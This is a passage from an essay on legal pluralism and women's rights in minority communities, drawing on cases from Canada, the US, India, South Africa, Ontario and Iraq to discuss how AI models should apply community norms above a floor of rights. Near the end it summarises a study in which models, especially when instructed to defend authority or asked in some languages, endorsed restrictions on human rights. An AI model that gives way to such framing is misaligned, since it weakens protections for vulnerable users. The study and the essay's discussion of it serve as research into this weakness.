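Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from the Tobique Reserve in Canada, had a similar complaint, but hers was against Canada. In 1970 she married a man who was not an "Indian" (the term in Canadian law). She lost her own Indian status as a result, although an Indian man who married a non-Indian woman kept his. After her marriage broke up, she returned to the reserve with her children because she had nowhere else to live. She had no right to be there, and according to her submission, she could stay only because supporters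 in the band had threatened violence if anyone tried to remove her.

Canada's Parliament made the rule in her case, and Canada defended it as an external protection. It argued, as the UN Human Rights Committee recorded in *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), that Indian families had traditionally traced descent through men, and that nineteenth-century farming communities had feared losing reserve land to white husbands more than to white wives. Lovelace denied that the tradition was patrilineal. A later government account, Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Background on Indian registration*, largely supports her. It describes earlier colonial definitions of an Indian as "mostly sex neutral" and dates the rule against women who married non-Indians to an 1869 statute.

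The rule also did a poor job of keeping outsiders off the land, which was its supposed purpose. Canada told the committee that from 1965 to 1978 an average of 510 Indian women a year had married non-Indian men, while 448 Indian men a year had married non-Indian women. The rule expelled those Indian women and gave status to the non-Indian wives. It fails both tests, because Canada could have protected the land by denying rights to incoming spouses of either sex, and because the restriction fell only on women.

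The committee found for Lovelace on a ground that neither side in *Martinez* had relied on. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right of members of a minority to enjoy their culture "in community with the other members of their group". Lovelace could do that only at Tobique. The committee accepted that somebody must define who may live on a reserve, but thought keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. It did not decide whether the rule discriminated against women, partly because she had married before the covenant bound Canada. One member, Nejib Bouziri, wrote separately that the rule did discriminate against women.

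The reasoning is valuable because it treats an excluded woman as someone who holds the minority's rights rather than as a threat to them. She was claiming the right to belong, which many people in internal minorities also want. An assistant will misunderstand them if it treats their situation only as a choice between tradition and freedom.

### What happened afterwards

Canada amended its law in 1985, partly because of *Lovelace*. Women no longer lost status by marrying out, those who had lost it could apply to get it back, and non-Indian wives stopped gaining it. But First Nations leaders feared that the returning families would strain housing and land, and that many new registrants would have no ties to any community. Parliament responded by limiting how far status could be passed down. A person with two entitled parents is registered under section 6(1). If she has a child with someone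 who has no status, the child is registered under section 6(2), with the same benefits. If that child also has a child with someone who has no status, the grandchild has no status.

This "second-generation cut-off" applies to men and women alike, so it formally passes one of the tests that the old rule failed. But it disadvantages grandchildren, who had no say in whom their parents or grandparents married. Grace Blake, a delegate to the Dene National Assembly, warned that these children can miss out on health care, school funding and treaty recognition, and that their band may leave them off its list. *Proposed changes to second generation cut-off are in Liberals' hands* (Bulowski, 2026) quotes Blake and reports that the assembly supports Bill S-2, which would end the cut-off.

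The government wrote S-2 for a narrower purpose. According to Indigenous Services Canada, the bill would restore rights to about 3,500 people whose families had given up or lost them, but would not fix the cut-off. In December 2025 the Senate added a rule that one parent with status is enough (Anishinabek Nation, *Edbendaagzijig Evolution*, 2026). The senator behind the change said that some 500 First Nations supported it (Passafiume, *Senator, MP, advocate call on Ottawa to pass Indian Act status*, 2026). The responsible minister agreed that the cut-off must end but promised separate legislation by the end of 2026 (Murray, *ISC Minister Pushing to curb Second-Generation Cut-Off Legislation*, 2026). On 22 October 2026, 45 years after Lovelace won, Liberal members of a House committee voted against moving the bill forward. The Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs and its allies called the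 vote a dismissal of decades of work by First Nations women (UBCIC, *Carney Government Regresses on Women's Rights*, 2026).

Santa Clara Pueblo changed its rule without a court order. Members voted overwhelmingly for a change in 2012, according to *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012), and the council repealed the ordinance in December 2014, as Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025) shows. This gives some support to the Supreme Court's decision not to intervene, since a reform that members voted for is probably more secure than one imposed by a judge. But the repeal came 36 years after the judgment, when children born that year were well into adulthood.

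The new rules still treat the older children differently. Santa Clara Pueblo's current membership code, *Title IV* (2026), lets the council admit a child born since the repeal by majority vote if either parent is a member. Somebody born earlier with one member parent has to file an application that covers, among other things, how well she speaks Tewa, whether she has taken part in traditional activities, and whether she has ever "disregarded or disobeyed" a decision of the council. The council may interview her, need not explain its decision, and can admit her conditionally for up to two years. No court may review the decision. The questions about language and participation would have helped Audrey Martinez, who was Santa Claran in every way except legally. The question about obedience gives prospective applicants a reason not to quarrel with the council.

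### Maintenance and divorce in India

In India the dispute was over what a husband owes a wife he has divorced. Shah Bano married a lawyer in 1932 and had five children with him. He drove her out of the house in 1975. In April 1978 she asked a magistrate for 500 rupees a month under section 125 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which requires people with means to support close relatives who cannot support themselves. That November her husband divorced her by pronouncing an irrevocable talaq, the husband's unilateral divorce in Muslim law. He then argued that he owed her nothing beyond her mahr, the sum a husband settles on his wife at marriage, and support during iddat, a waiting period of about three months after a divorce. The magistrate awarded her 25 rupees a month, and a higher court raised this to 179.20, less than 4 per cent of his monthly income of about 5,000 rupees.

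The Supreme Court dismissed his appeal. Chief Justice Chandrachud (1985), in *Mohd. Ahmed Khan vs Shah Bano Begum And Ors*, held that section 125 applies regardless of the spouses' religion and overrides personal law where the two conflict. Although that was enough to decide the case, he also interpreted two verses of the Quran as requiring husbands to provide for the wives they divorce, and complained that the constitution's promise of a common civil code had become "a dead letter".

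Many Muslims thought the court was telling them what their scripture meant and that their law should disappear. In November 1985, after visits from religious leaders, Shah Bano publicly rejected the judgment she had won. Parliament then passed the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act 1986. It gave a divorced woman "a reasonable and fair provision and maintenance" from her former husband within the iddat period. After that, if she was destitute, a magistrate could order her prospective heirs to support her or, if they could not, a board that manages Muslim charitable property.

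Danial Latifi, who had been one of Shah Bano's lawyers, challenged the act. Justice Rajendra Babu (2001) set out the arguments in *Danial Latifi & Anr. vs. Union of India*. Latifi's side said that the act denied Muslim women a protection against destitution that every other woman in India had. The government replied that personal law was a legitimate basis for treating communities differently. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board argued that wider families already supported divorced women in Muslim society, so there was no need to burden a former husband. This argument relies on the community's general practice and offers little to a woman whose relatives are poor or have sided with her husband.

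The court upheld the act by reading it in a way its drafters probably did not intend. It held that "within the iddat period" was only the deadline for payment, so the husband had three months to provide for the rest of his former wife's life. Parliament had passed the act to undo *Shah Bano*, but the court's reading preserved most of that ruling. In 2024 the Supreme Court went further and held that a divorced Muslim woman may use section 125 as well.

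In 2015, Shayara Bano received a letter in which her husband pronounced talaq three times at once, ending a marriage of about fifteen years. In *Shayara Bano v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court set aside this form of instant divorce by three votes to two. Two judges in the majority held that it was arbitrary because it left no chance of reconciliation, and therefore unconstitutional. Kurian Joseph, who cast the deciding vote, reasoned that the Quran does not permit it, so it had never been valid Islamic law. Muslim women's groups had been making this kind of argument from within the tradition for years. The dissenters thought the practice was part of the faith and a matter for Parliament. Two years later, Parliament made it a crime with up to three years in prison. Critics pointed out that a husband in prison is unlikely to pay maintenance.

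Supporters of a uniform civil code say that one family law for everyone would end these struggles. By 2026, individual states rather than Parliament were introducing such codes. Goa had kept a common code from Portuguese rule. In January 2025, Uttarakhand became the first state since independence to bring one into force, and Gujarat appointed a committee to draft its own the following month. Uttarakhand's code benefits women by banning polygamy and giving sons and daughters equal shares of an inheritance, but it isn't fully uniform because it exempts the Scheduled Tribes.

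As passed, the uniform law also requires unmarried couples who live together to register with the state, and requires the registrar to inform the parents if either partner is under 21. The law could therefore help parents find a 19-year-old daughter who had left home to live with a man they rejected. A uniform rule protects an internal minority only as far as the people who write it care about that minority, and legislators chosen by a national majority may share the parents' views.

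### A carpenter's house

The South African case concerned two girls, aged nine and two when their mother sued, according to ESCR-Net's *Bhe v. Magistrate Khayelitsha & Ors*. Their father was a carpenter and their mother, Ms Bhe, a domestic worker. According to the judgment of the Constitutional Court of South Africa, the family lived in a temporary shelter in Khayelitsha, outside Cape Town. The father had used state housing subsidies to buy the plot and materials for a house, but died before he could build it. Under the customary rule of male primogeniture, his property passed to his nearest male relative in the male line, the girls' grandfather, who planned to sell the plot to pay for the funeral.

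Under the rule, the heir originally took over the dead man's duties along with his cattle, and had to house and feed everyone who had depended on him. That may have protected widows and children reasonably well when the family lived on one homestead. In a city, the heir could take the house without supporting the children, and courts continued to enforce his rights more reliably than his duties. An AI assistant's default could also separate rights from duties, for example if the assistant told a daughter what she owes her parents but not what her tradition says they owe her.

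The court struck the rule down in 2004, together with parts of the Black Administration Act, which white governments had used to apply it. Estates that would have gone to male heirs must now follow the ordinary Intestate Succession Act, with special provision for men who left more than one wife, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa. Justice Ngcobo dissented in part. He would have developed the customary rule so that women could inherit too, as the court later developed Tsonga custom in *Mayelane*. *To Develop or Not to Develop the Customary Law*, a comment on the case, focuses on this choice of remedy.

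Ngcobo's approach would have left the community with its own customary law of inheritance, while the majority's gave the girls a clear answer at once. The majority's choice seems better for two children whose grandfather was about to sell their home. But customary law was already changing in practice, as living customary law does, and the court passed up a chance to recognize that change. Parliament settled the rules by statute in 2009.

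### Shachar's paradox and her remedy

Ayelet Shachar, in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), explains why women so often lose out in these cases. A state that accommodates a minority usually gives it authority over family law. Groups also use family law to decide who will belong to the next generation, so those that feel threatened tend to control marriage and children most tightly, and therefore women. Accommodation then strengthens the people who exercise that control. A policy meant to make a group more equal can thus make some of its members less equal, which Shachar calls the paradox of multicultural vulnerability.

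Like Okin, Shachar rejects the reply that a woman who objects should give up either her community or her rights as a citizen. Her alternative puts each person under two authorities.

1. Divide each legal field into sub-matters. Family law does two main jobs. It settles status, such as who is married and which group a child belongs to, and it distributes things, such as property, maintenance and custody.
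2. Give neither the state nor the group all the sub-matters in a field. The group might decide whether a couple is divorced, and the state might decide who keeps the house. Shachar calls this the no-monopoly rule.
3. Set reversal points in advance. If one authority fails to give a member a remedy on its own sub-matter, she may take that sub-matter to the other authority without leaving the group.
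4. Let the pressure work. An authority that keeps failing women will lose their cases, so its leaders have a reason to reform.

Existing law has come close to this division. In *Shah Bano*, the court left the husband's talaq in force and took only the question of money away from personal law. Santa Clara's current code also splits up membership. Conditional members receive health care and schooling and may hunt and fish on tribal land, but they can't vote or hold a land assignment. Under Shachar's scheme, the Pueblo might have kept the power to decide who was Santa Claran while Audrey Martinez kept the right to live in her mother's house.

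The most damaging objection is that power over one sub-matter can bring power over the others. In Israel, rabbinical courts control divorce between Jews, while civil family courts can divide the property. But a Jewish divorce requires the husband to give his wife a document called a get, and some husbands refuse until she gives up part of the house or her claim to support. The civil court may award her half the property, which she then trades away to get the divorce. Israel reduced this leverage in 2008 by letting courts divide property before the divorce. Lawmakers can reduce such leverage only once they notice it, however, and they are unlikely to foresee every case.

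Other critics doubt that the women who most need a reversal point would use it. Going to the state court is public, and relatives may punish a woman for it as they would for leaving the community. Shachar's scheme reduces what she stands to lose, because she remains a member in law, but it can't stop her family from shunning her.

The competition in the fourth step may not lead to reform. Group leaders who fear losing cases to the other court might reform, or they might resist and treat anyone who uses it as a traitor. Shachar herself describes groups that respond to outside pressure by hardening their traditions. India has examples of both responses. The reaction to *Shah Bano* produced the 1986 act, while Kurian Joseph's opinion in 2017 drew on reformers within Islam. The response probably depends a good deal on how the outside authority behaves, since a court that rules only on maintenance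 is easier to accept than one that also interprets the Quran.

These objections weaken Shachar's remedy, but they do not support full group control or full state control. Full group control left Julia Martinez with no remedy outside the group, and Uttarakhand's code shows that full state control can also fail young women.

### Women's rights across countries

Individual cases can't show whether religious family law usually harms women. The political scientists Mala Htun and Laurel Weldon compared family law in 70 countries from 1975 to 2005, including laws on divorce, property and a wife's right to work. They found that discriminatory laws were most common where the state and religious authorities were closely tied. A state that gives clergy official power over the family also tends to make any reform look like an attack on the faith, which helps explain why such laws last.

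This is a correlation, and countries that enforce religious law differ from others in many ways. It also bears only partly on pluralism, because a state can enforce one religion's family law on everybody, leaving women no second authority to turn to. The finding supports the narrower conclusion that a religious norm becomes harder to change once an outside power has made it official. A company that made one version of a tradition the default for millions of users could have a similar, mild effect.

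In *Human Rights under State-Enforced Religious Family Laws in Israel, Egypt and India* (2013), Yüksel Sezgin found that state-enforced religious law restricted people's rights in all three countries, and women's most of all. Some people worked around the law by moving between courts or marriage laws. Others, including women's groups, challenged the official interpretation of a religious text with their own. These reformers were often devout. An assistant that summarized only a tradition's official position would leave out the members who were trying to change it.

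### Dividing the question about marriage

Shachar's first step can apply to the 19-year-old's conversation. "Do I have to marry him?" contains several questions, and their answers need not all come from the same source.

| Part | A question she might ask | Where the answer should start |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual and etiquette | Who tells his family, and in what words? | Her community's custom, with its variations |
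| Moral advice | Is it wrong to disappoint my parents? | Several views, including rival ones within her tradition, unless she asks for one |
| Legal rights | Can they make me marry him? | The law that applies to her |
| Safety | My brother has taken my passport. What do I do? | The same protection as for anybody else |

A community default could reasonably govern only the first part. If the assistant wrongly takes her for a member, she gets odd advice about who should make a phone call, and she will probably notice. A general assistant is also least useful on matters of custom, because it might tell her to send the man a polite message when everyone involved would expect an aunt to speak to his mother.

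The second part should be shared between authorities, and those from her tradition should include the ones most likely to support her, such as scholars who hold that a marriage without the bride's free consent is invalid. If she needs a religious court to recognize her status, the assistant should tell her what that court would say, but should not present that as the limit of her rights. If her brother has her passport, advising her to consult a respected elder could send her to the person who told him to take it.

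Separating etiquette from choice runs into the same problem as Shachar's scheme, because a rule about one can decide the other. If custom says that a modest daughter lets her father give the answer, then an accurate reply about manners leaves the decision to him. The assistant should therefore apply custom to how she carries out a choice and never to whether she has one. Some questions can't be separated like this, and the assistant should treat them as moral advice.

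Reversal points are easier to build into an assistant than into a legal system. A company could decide in advance that the assistant must offer a woman an outside source, unprompted, whenever advice from the tradition depends on somebody else's permission or the adviser it would suggest is the person pressuring her. Consulting that source is far easier and less risky for her than going to a state court, as long as nobody else reads her phone. In a legal system, reversal points also put pressure on the community to reform, because a rabbinical court knows when a wife takes her case elsewhere. An assistant would not create that pressure, because the community does not know that its daughters keep asking for a second opinion.

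### Whom a majority default would hide

Even a default limited to custom depends on some record of what the community thinks, and a record built from majority opinion will tend to miss internal minorities. Imagine a community of 1,000 adults, of whom 100 are unmarried women under 25. Seventy of these women think a daughter may refuse a match without giving a reason, and the other 30 think she should accept it. Among the remaining 900 adults, 90 per cent think she should accept, which brings the total to 84 per cent of the community. An assistant that learned its default from a poll of this community would summarise the community's opinion accurately, but it would tell a young unmarried woman to accept a match even though most women in her position disagree.

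The majority view becomes more dominant as dissenters leave. If 40 of the 70 dissenting young women move away, the share of adults who say she should accept rises from 84 per cent to 87.5 per cent (840 of the remaining 960). The community looks more united although nobody has changed their mind, and a company that updated its default every year would make it stricter. The young women who stayed would also look evenly divided, although 70 per cent of the original group favored refusal.

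Both calculations depend on everyone answering honestly. Votes on a forum, like those in CommunityBench, do not show whether any daughters were among the voters. Answers may also be dishonest. Shah Bano publicly rejected her own victory, and a survey taken in her city that winter might have recorded her as content with a law that, as her husband read it, gave her nothing beyond her mahr and about three months' support. People who depend on others for a home have good reasons to say what those others want to hear, and weighting the results cannot recover the views they withheld.

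Asking the affected group separately would help. In the example, a company that polled the young women separately would see the disagreement that the 84 per cent figure does not show, and could have the assistant mention it. Having an outsider collect answers privately would also help. But some of the women will sincerely defend the custom, so a default based on the majority view among them would still overlook a smaller minority. In a very small community, the company should also be careful how it reports the results. If only three unmarried women live there, reporting that two of them object would soon reveal who they are.

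## Conflicts with universal rights

With a better poll, a company would learn more about what young women in a community want, but the 19-year-old's right to refuse a husband doesn't depend on the result. She would have that right even if every other woman in her community thought she should accept. Her right to refuse is part of the floor, which no community's norms may weaken.

Courts enforce a floor by annulling marriages and ordering payments. An assistant can only choose what to tell people and what to refuse to do, so its floor is mostly information it must not withhold and help it must never give. An assistant's floor is therefore much less intrusive than a court's, since telling the woman that she may refuse takes one sentence and leaves her free to accept.

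### What belongs to the floor, and who decides

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 16 requires the free and full consent of both spouses to a marriage, and Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion. But the declaration also protects parents, who may practice and teach their faith and, under Article 26, have a prior right to choose their children's education. A conflict between custom and rights is therefore often also a conflict between two people's rights, which a list of rights won't settle.

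Governments have also made exceptions to the treaties that turned the declaration into binding law. Iraq joined the 1979 convention on discrimination against women in 1986 with a reservation to the article on marriage. If an AI company limited the rules its assistant follows in every community to what every state has accepted without reservation, it would leave out much of what women in strict communities need.

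*Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and justice, lists other standards that a model might follow, including average opinion, expert opinion, what a democracy can agree on, and the needs of the people most at risk. Average opinion is a poor choice for a floor of rights, since a floor is largely meant to protect people from the majority. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends law as a source for AI rules because legitimate institutions made it, which is attractive for a company that nobody elected. But this approach fails when the law itself threatens a person's rights, as it does for a convert in a country that punishes apostasy.

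An assistant could reasonably start from internationally recognized rights and add any stronger protection in local law. The company that makes the assistant would still have to interpret those rights, as OpenAI already does when it writes rules that no user or business can override. The company should publish its interpretation and admit that it is making a choice.

### Five ways to enforce it

Plural legal systems have used several techniques when a community's norms conflict with rights, often in combination.

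| Technique | How it works | Example | Equivalent in an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional supremacy | Courts strike down norms that breach the constitution | South Africa, in *Bhe* | A hard rule overrides every community default |
| Repugnancy clause | Judges apply custom unless it offends a general standard of justice | British colonies in Africa | The model sets aside a norm it judges harmful |
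| Optional jurisdiction | Community law applies only to people who choose it | Greece since 2018 | The user turns on a setting |
| Review of decisions | A state court checks a religious decision before enforcing it | Greek courts and the muftis | A second model or a person checks the answer |
| Refusal | The state gives community law no legal force | Ontario's family arbitration law of 2006 | Everyone gets the same default |

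Repugnancy clauses leave the most to individual judgment. In a 1931 appeal from Nigeria, *Eshugbayi Eleko*, the Privy Council in London limited judges' discretion under these clauses. A community could make its own harsh custom milder over time, but a court could only accept or reject the custom as it stood.

This limit is useful for assistants too. An assistant might soften a norm that seems objectionable, for example by telling a user that her tradition leaves divorce entirely to her when most of its authorities say otherwise. She might then rely on that answer in a religious court. The assistant should report the norm accurately and explain separately what rights she has.

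### Turkey and the case against plural law

The leading European judgment against plural law is the European Court of Human Rights' *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003). Refah won about 22 per cent of the vote in 1995 and became the largest party in parliament. It entered government in 1996 under its chairman, Necmettin Erbakan. In January 1998 Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party for activities against secularism.

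One ground was a speech Erbakan made to parliament in 1993. "There must be several legal systems," he said, and each citizen should choose among them "within a framework of general principles". Refah's lawyers described the idea as freedom of contract and freedom to choose a court, while the party's critics saw it as a first step towards theocracy.

All 17 judges in Strasbourg upheld the dissolution, finding Refah's plan incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights for two reasons. The plan would end the state's role as the guarantor of individual rights and neutral organizer of religious life, since people would have to obey fixed religious rules. The court added that a state must ensure everyone enjoys Convention rights "without being able to waive them". The plan would also discriminate by sorting people by religion in every field of public and private law.

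The judgment is weaker authority against plural law than it first appears. The case also concerned a party whose leading members had talked of using force and introducing sharia, and the judges expressly declined to give an opinion on plural legal systems in the abstract. Their reasoning on the plan doesn't discuss Erbakan's "general principles", which might have set minimum standards for every legal system. Judge Kovler agreed with the result but, citing Griffiths's 1986 article, regretted that the court had missed a chance to analyze legal pluralism. He pointed out that constitutional lawyers accept different personal status for minorities under certain conditions. He wrote that finding a compromise between communities and the wider society is harder than rejecting the idea at the outset.

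The court's objection to sorting everyone by religion applies to an assistant that gives each user a community default on every subject, but hardly to one that suggests an aunt should phone the other family. The point about waiver is more useful. In law, a poorer spouse may sign away a right and never get it back, but a user who tells an assistant "no lawyers, please, just what my faith teaches" gives up very little, because she can ask about lawyers tomorrow. The assistant can respect her request unless she seems to be in danger, but it shouldn't let a parent, school or congregation make the same request for her.

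### Ontario's dispute over religious arbitration

Ontario considered a much narrower kind of plural law. Arbitration lets people choose a private decision-maker, and the province's courts would enforce the result. Several faiths already used it for family disputes when the Islamic Institute of Civil Justice announced plans for what the press called a "Sharia Court". In June 2004 the government asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general and minister responsible for women's issues, to review the practice.

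That December Boyd (2004), in *Dispute Resolution in Family Law*, recommended keeping religious arbitration under stricter controls. An arbitrator could not grant a divorce or decide who was a child's parent, but could divide property or set support. Boyd proposed that:

- arbitrators interview the parties separately about violence and unequal power before anyone signs;
- each party receive a written statement of the religious principles involved, and either get independent legal advice or explicitly waive it;
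- an arbitration clause in a marriage contract bind nobody unless both spouses confirm it in writing once a dispute has arisen;
- courts be able to set aside a decision that harms a child's interests, among other grounds, and the parties be unable to waive this protection.

Arbitrators would also have to give the government summaries of their decisions without names, so that researchers could study them.

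Boyd argued that the arbitration act brought into the open a kind of decision-making that communities already practiced informally. Opponents thought family pressure would make a woman's consent worthless. The option to waive legal advice was a weakness, since relatives who can press a woman into arbitration can also press her to sign a waiver.

In September 2005 the premier, Dalton McGuinty, rejected religious arbitration and promised one law for all Ontarians. The Family Statute Law Amendment Act of 2006 gave legal force only to family arbitration conducted under Canadian law. It affected Jewish and Christian tribunals as well as Muslim ones. The province kept much of Boyd's scheme for the remaining arbitration, including screening for violence, and made independent legal advice compulsory.

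The 2006 act also explicitly preserves everyone's right to get advice from any source. A rabbi or imam may still tell a couple how to divide their house, and the couple may follow the advice, but a court won't enforce it. This arrangement probably protects a wife who is willing to go to court better than Boyd's plan would have. It does less for a wife who follows the advice because her family expects her to, since nobody interviews her alone or records what happened.

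An assistant's advice has no legal force, so Ontario's refusal is no reason to forbid a religious setting. But several of Boyd's safeguards would also suit advice. A user could read what a religious setting changes before turning it on, and the company could publish anonymous summaries of the assistant's answers on marriage and divorce. An assistant can't easily interview a user alone. It can ask whether someone else is reading, but that person may type the reply.

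### Iraq's amendment of 2025

Iraq has moved in the opposite direction. Since 1959, a single personal status law had governed marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance for Muslims of different sects. An amendment that took effect on 17 February 2025 lets couples choose between that law and a code based on the Jaafari school of Shia Islam. The Jaafari rules apply only to Shia Iraqis, according to *Iraq*, a Library of Congress report (Sadek, 2025). According to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, Muslim couples must declare their sect when they marry, Sunni couples remain under the 1959 law, and couples can't change their choice later.

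Parliament approved the code itself on 27 August 2025. Shafaq News' *Iraq passes code on Shia personal status* (2025) reports that it has 337 provisions and that 167 lawmakers voted for it. The amendment had passed earlier that year in a single vote with an amnesty law and a property law. Rudaw reports that the combined vote pushed factions into supporting measures they might otherwise have opposed.

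The code's jurisdiction is formally optional, but Human Rights Watch's *Iraq* (2025), published in October after the code passed, describes how little this protects wives. A husband can convert an existing marriage contract to the code without his wife's consent or knowledge, and he can divorce her without telling her. A wife may write a ban on polygamy into the contract, but if her husband breaks it, his second marriage remains valid "even if he is a sinner according to Islamic law".

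The code also transfers the care of children to their father after the age of seven, regardless of the children's interests. Shafaq News' *Iraq's Jaafari code turns citizenship into sect* (2026) compares two seven-year-olds living with their divorced mothers. One stays with his mother under the 1959 law, but the other could have to move because a different law governs his parents' marriage. In March 2025 Human Rights Watch had credited campaigners with keeping the existing provisions on marriage age, custody and polygamy in the amendment, but the code did not preserve at least the custody provisions.

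Ghazal H. divorced in 2015, after a court convicted her husband of assaulting her. He had fractured her skull and broken a rib. In September 2025 she received a summons because her former husband wanted the court to apply the new code to their marriage and end her guardianship of their ten-year-old son. She had married under the 1959 law, and nobody had asked her to choose a different one.

One woman's case can't show how often this happens, and the effects on child marriage are even harder to measure. Human Rights Watch's *Marriage Without Safeguards* (2026) argues that the code makes child marriage easier, but it opens with a child marriage that the author saw in a Baghdad court in May 2023, before the amendment, when religious leaders were already conducting unregistered marriages. Campaigners did defeat a draft that would have allowed girls to marry at nine.

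964media's *Court upholds controversial amendment to Personal Status Law* reports that Iraq's Federal Supreme Court upheld the amendment because Article 41 of the constitution lets Iraqis regulate personal status "according to their religions, sects, beliefs, or choices". Article 14 guarantees equality before the law regardless of sex or sect. Constitutional supremacy protects women only if judges give Article 14 at least as much weight as Article 41.

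India's Supreme Court ruled in *Sarla Mudgal* that one spouse could not alone change the law governing a marriage. The Iraqi code gives husbands that power, so a choice meant for couples belongs only to men. An assistant would repeat this mistake on a small scale if a husband could change what his wife reads about divorce by turning on a religious setting for their shared account. Each adult needs a separate setting, and the floor has to apply to the wife whichever setting her husband chooses.

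### Whose values are universal?

Some people would object that a minimum standard of human rights merely puts one community's norms above all the others. In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association worried that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, then still in draft, would be a statement of the values that prevailed in Western Europe and America. The General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948 with 48 states in favor, none against and eight abstaining. Saudi Arabia abstained, having objected to the articles on marriage and on changing one's religion.

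Those are the two articles the 19-year-old needs most. The disagreement wasn't simply between Islam and the West, since Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, cited the Quran to defend the freedom to change religion. He belonged to the Ahmadi community, which Pakistan's parliament declared non-Muslim in 1974, so his standing to speak for the tradition later came into dispute.

Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born legal scholar, thinks Muslims can and must arrive at human rights by reasoning within Islam. *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990) builds on the work of his teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, whom Sudan executed for apostasy in 1985. Jurists had traditionally let later verses of the Quran, from Muhammad's years governing Medina, override earlier ones from Mecca where the two conflicted. Taha held that the Medinan rules suited a seventh-century society, while the Meccan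 verses addressed all human beings as equals, so modern Muslims should base their public law on the Meccan verses. Most Muslim scholars have not accepted this argument, but it gives believers a reason for equality that comes from their own religion.

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1999), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues more generally that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. For example, a liberal may oppose torture because every person has dignity and a right to govern their own life, while a Thai Buddhist reformer may oppose it because of a commitment to nonviolence. Taylor thinks such agreement can be stable, and that the two may later come to understand each other's reasons.

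Such agreement has limits. An-Na'im himself examined the Quranic punishment of amputation for theft and doubted that reinterpretation would lead Muslims to abolish it in principle, although they could restrict its use almost to nothing. On a few subjects, then, it may be impossible to justify the right in question from within a tradition, or most believers may reject the justification.

AI researchers disagree in much the same way. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests anchoring AI systems to values that recur in many cultures, such as bodily safety, relationships and the ability to act on one's own choices, but warns against assuming a global consensus. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* denies that people build their ethics on a shared human core, and argues that a morality able to please everyone must be very thin if it exists at all. People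 feel violations of their own culture's particular rules just as strongly as violations of supposedly universal ones.

That seems true of how people feel, but a floor doesn't have to please everyone. If it needed the consent of every community's leaders, a daughter would be protected only if the people she may need protection from agreed to it. Not all critics of the Iraqi code are outsiders. Nadia Mahmood, who co-founded an Iraqi women's organization, told Human Rights Watch that the code reflects the views of Islamic parties, and she wants parliament to cancel it.

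Taylor's distinction also suggests that a religious setting could usefully change the reasons the assistant gives for the floor, while keeping the floor the same for everyone. A secular user would be told that marriage needs her consent because it's her life. A Muslim user who had asked for advice from within her faith would also be told that many jurists require the bride's consent, and which ones disagree. She could repeat those reasons to her father, who may not be persuaded by the United Nations' position.

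### Whether models hold to a floor

A company can set minimum standards that its model does not follow. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, March 2026) tests how readily models accept restrictions on the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The study used GPT-4.1 to write scenarios in which a government restricts a right. The scenarios covered 24 articles, with a mild and a severe restriction of each, in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster, which made 144 scenarios. Machine translation from English into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu brought the total to 1,152. Eleven models then wrote a paragraph about each scenario, and GPT-4.1 scored each paragraph from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

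Most models endorsed restrictions more when asked in Chinese or Hindi than in English or Spanish. The difference was most extreme for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose endorsement averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights more than limits on political and civil ones. Among individual rights, they endorsed limits least for freedom from torture and most for property, freedom of movement and education, all three of which a woman leaving a strict home is likely to need.

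Instructions mattered even more. Samway and colleagues told each model to be a staunch defender of individual rights, and then a staunch defender of government authority. In English, the average score differed by 3.10 points between the two instructions, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B scored 2.27 without instructions, among the lowest, but nearly 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 2.4 with the same instruction. However, it resisted best in English, so its protection may have been weaker in other languages.

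The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less willing to accept restrictions on rights. Some of the difference between languages may come from translation, since the researchers also translated the answers back into English before scoring them. The scores are rough. Two people who rated 100 answers gave the same score on only 56 per cent of them, though they were within one point on 95 per cent. In a small comparison on 20 scenarios, nine of the 11 models differed significantly from human raters in their written answers, and most of the nine were more willing to accept restrictions.

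The study also concerns governments, whereas a community default raises questions about parents, spouses and clergy. Still, a community default would often be a milder version of the instructions Samway and colleagues used. If "speak as a defender of authority" changes what a model says about detention, "answer from the norms of a traditional community" may change what it says about a daughter locked in her room. A company should test this directly, with fathers and elders in place of governments, before it relies on a one-sentence instruction to respect rights. It should run the test in the languages its users speak at home, because the floor should be the same for the 19-year-old who asks in Hindi and a friend in the same city who asks in English.

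### Proposals to divide norms into layers

Several researchers propose designing assistants in layers, with universal rules at the bottom and local norms or personal settings above. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) calls for a general ethical baseline that includes the protection of rights. Three other proposals give more detail on how to decide what belongs in each layer.

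| Proposal | What everyone gets | What may vary | How a norm gets its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaacov | A moral threshold that excludes indefensible arguments | The weight a community gives to acceptable values | Moral philosophy, corrected by cases where a theory leads somewhere terrible |
| Dönmez and Falenska | Limits on serious harm, deception and coercion | Local manners, then the user's preferences | An account of the morality that all rational people share |
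| Gârbacea | Accuracy, safety information and protection of third parties | Style, tone and emphasis | Whether the behavior affects people other than the user |

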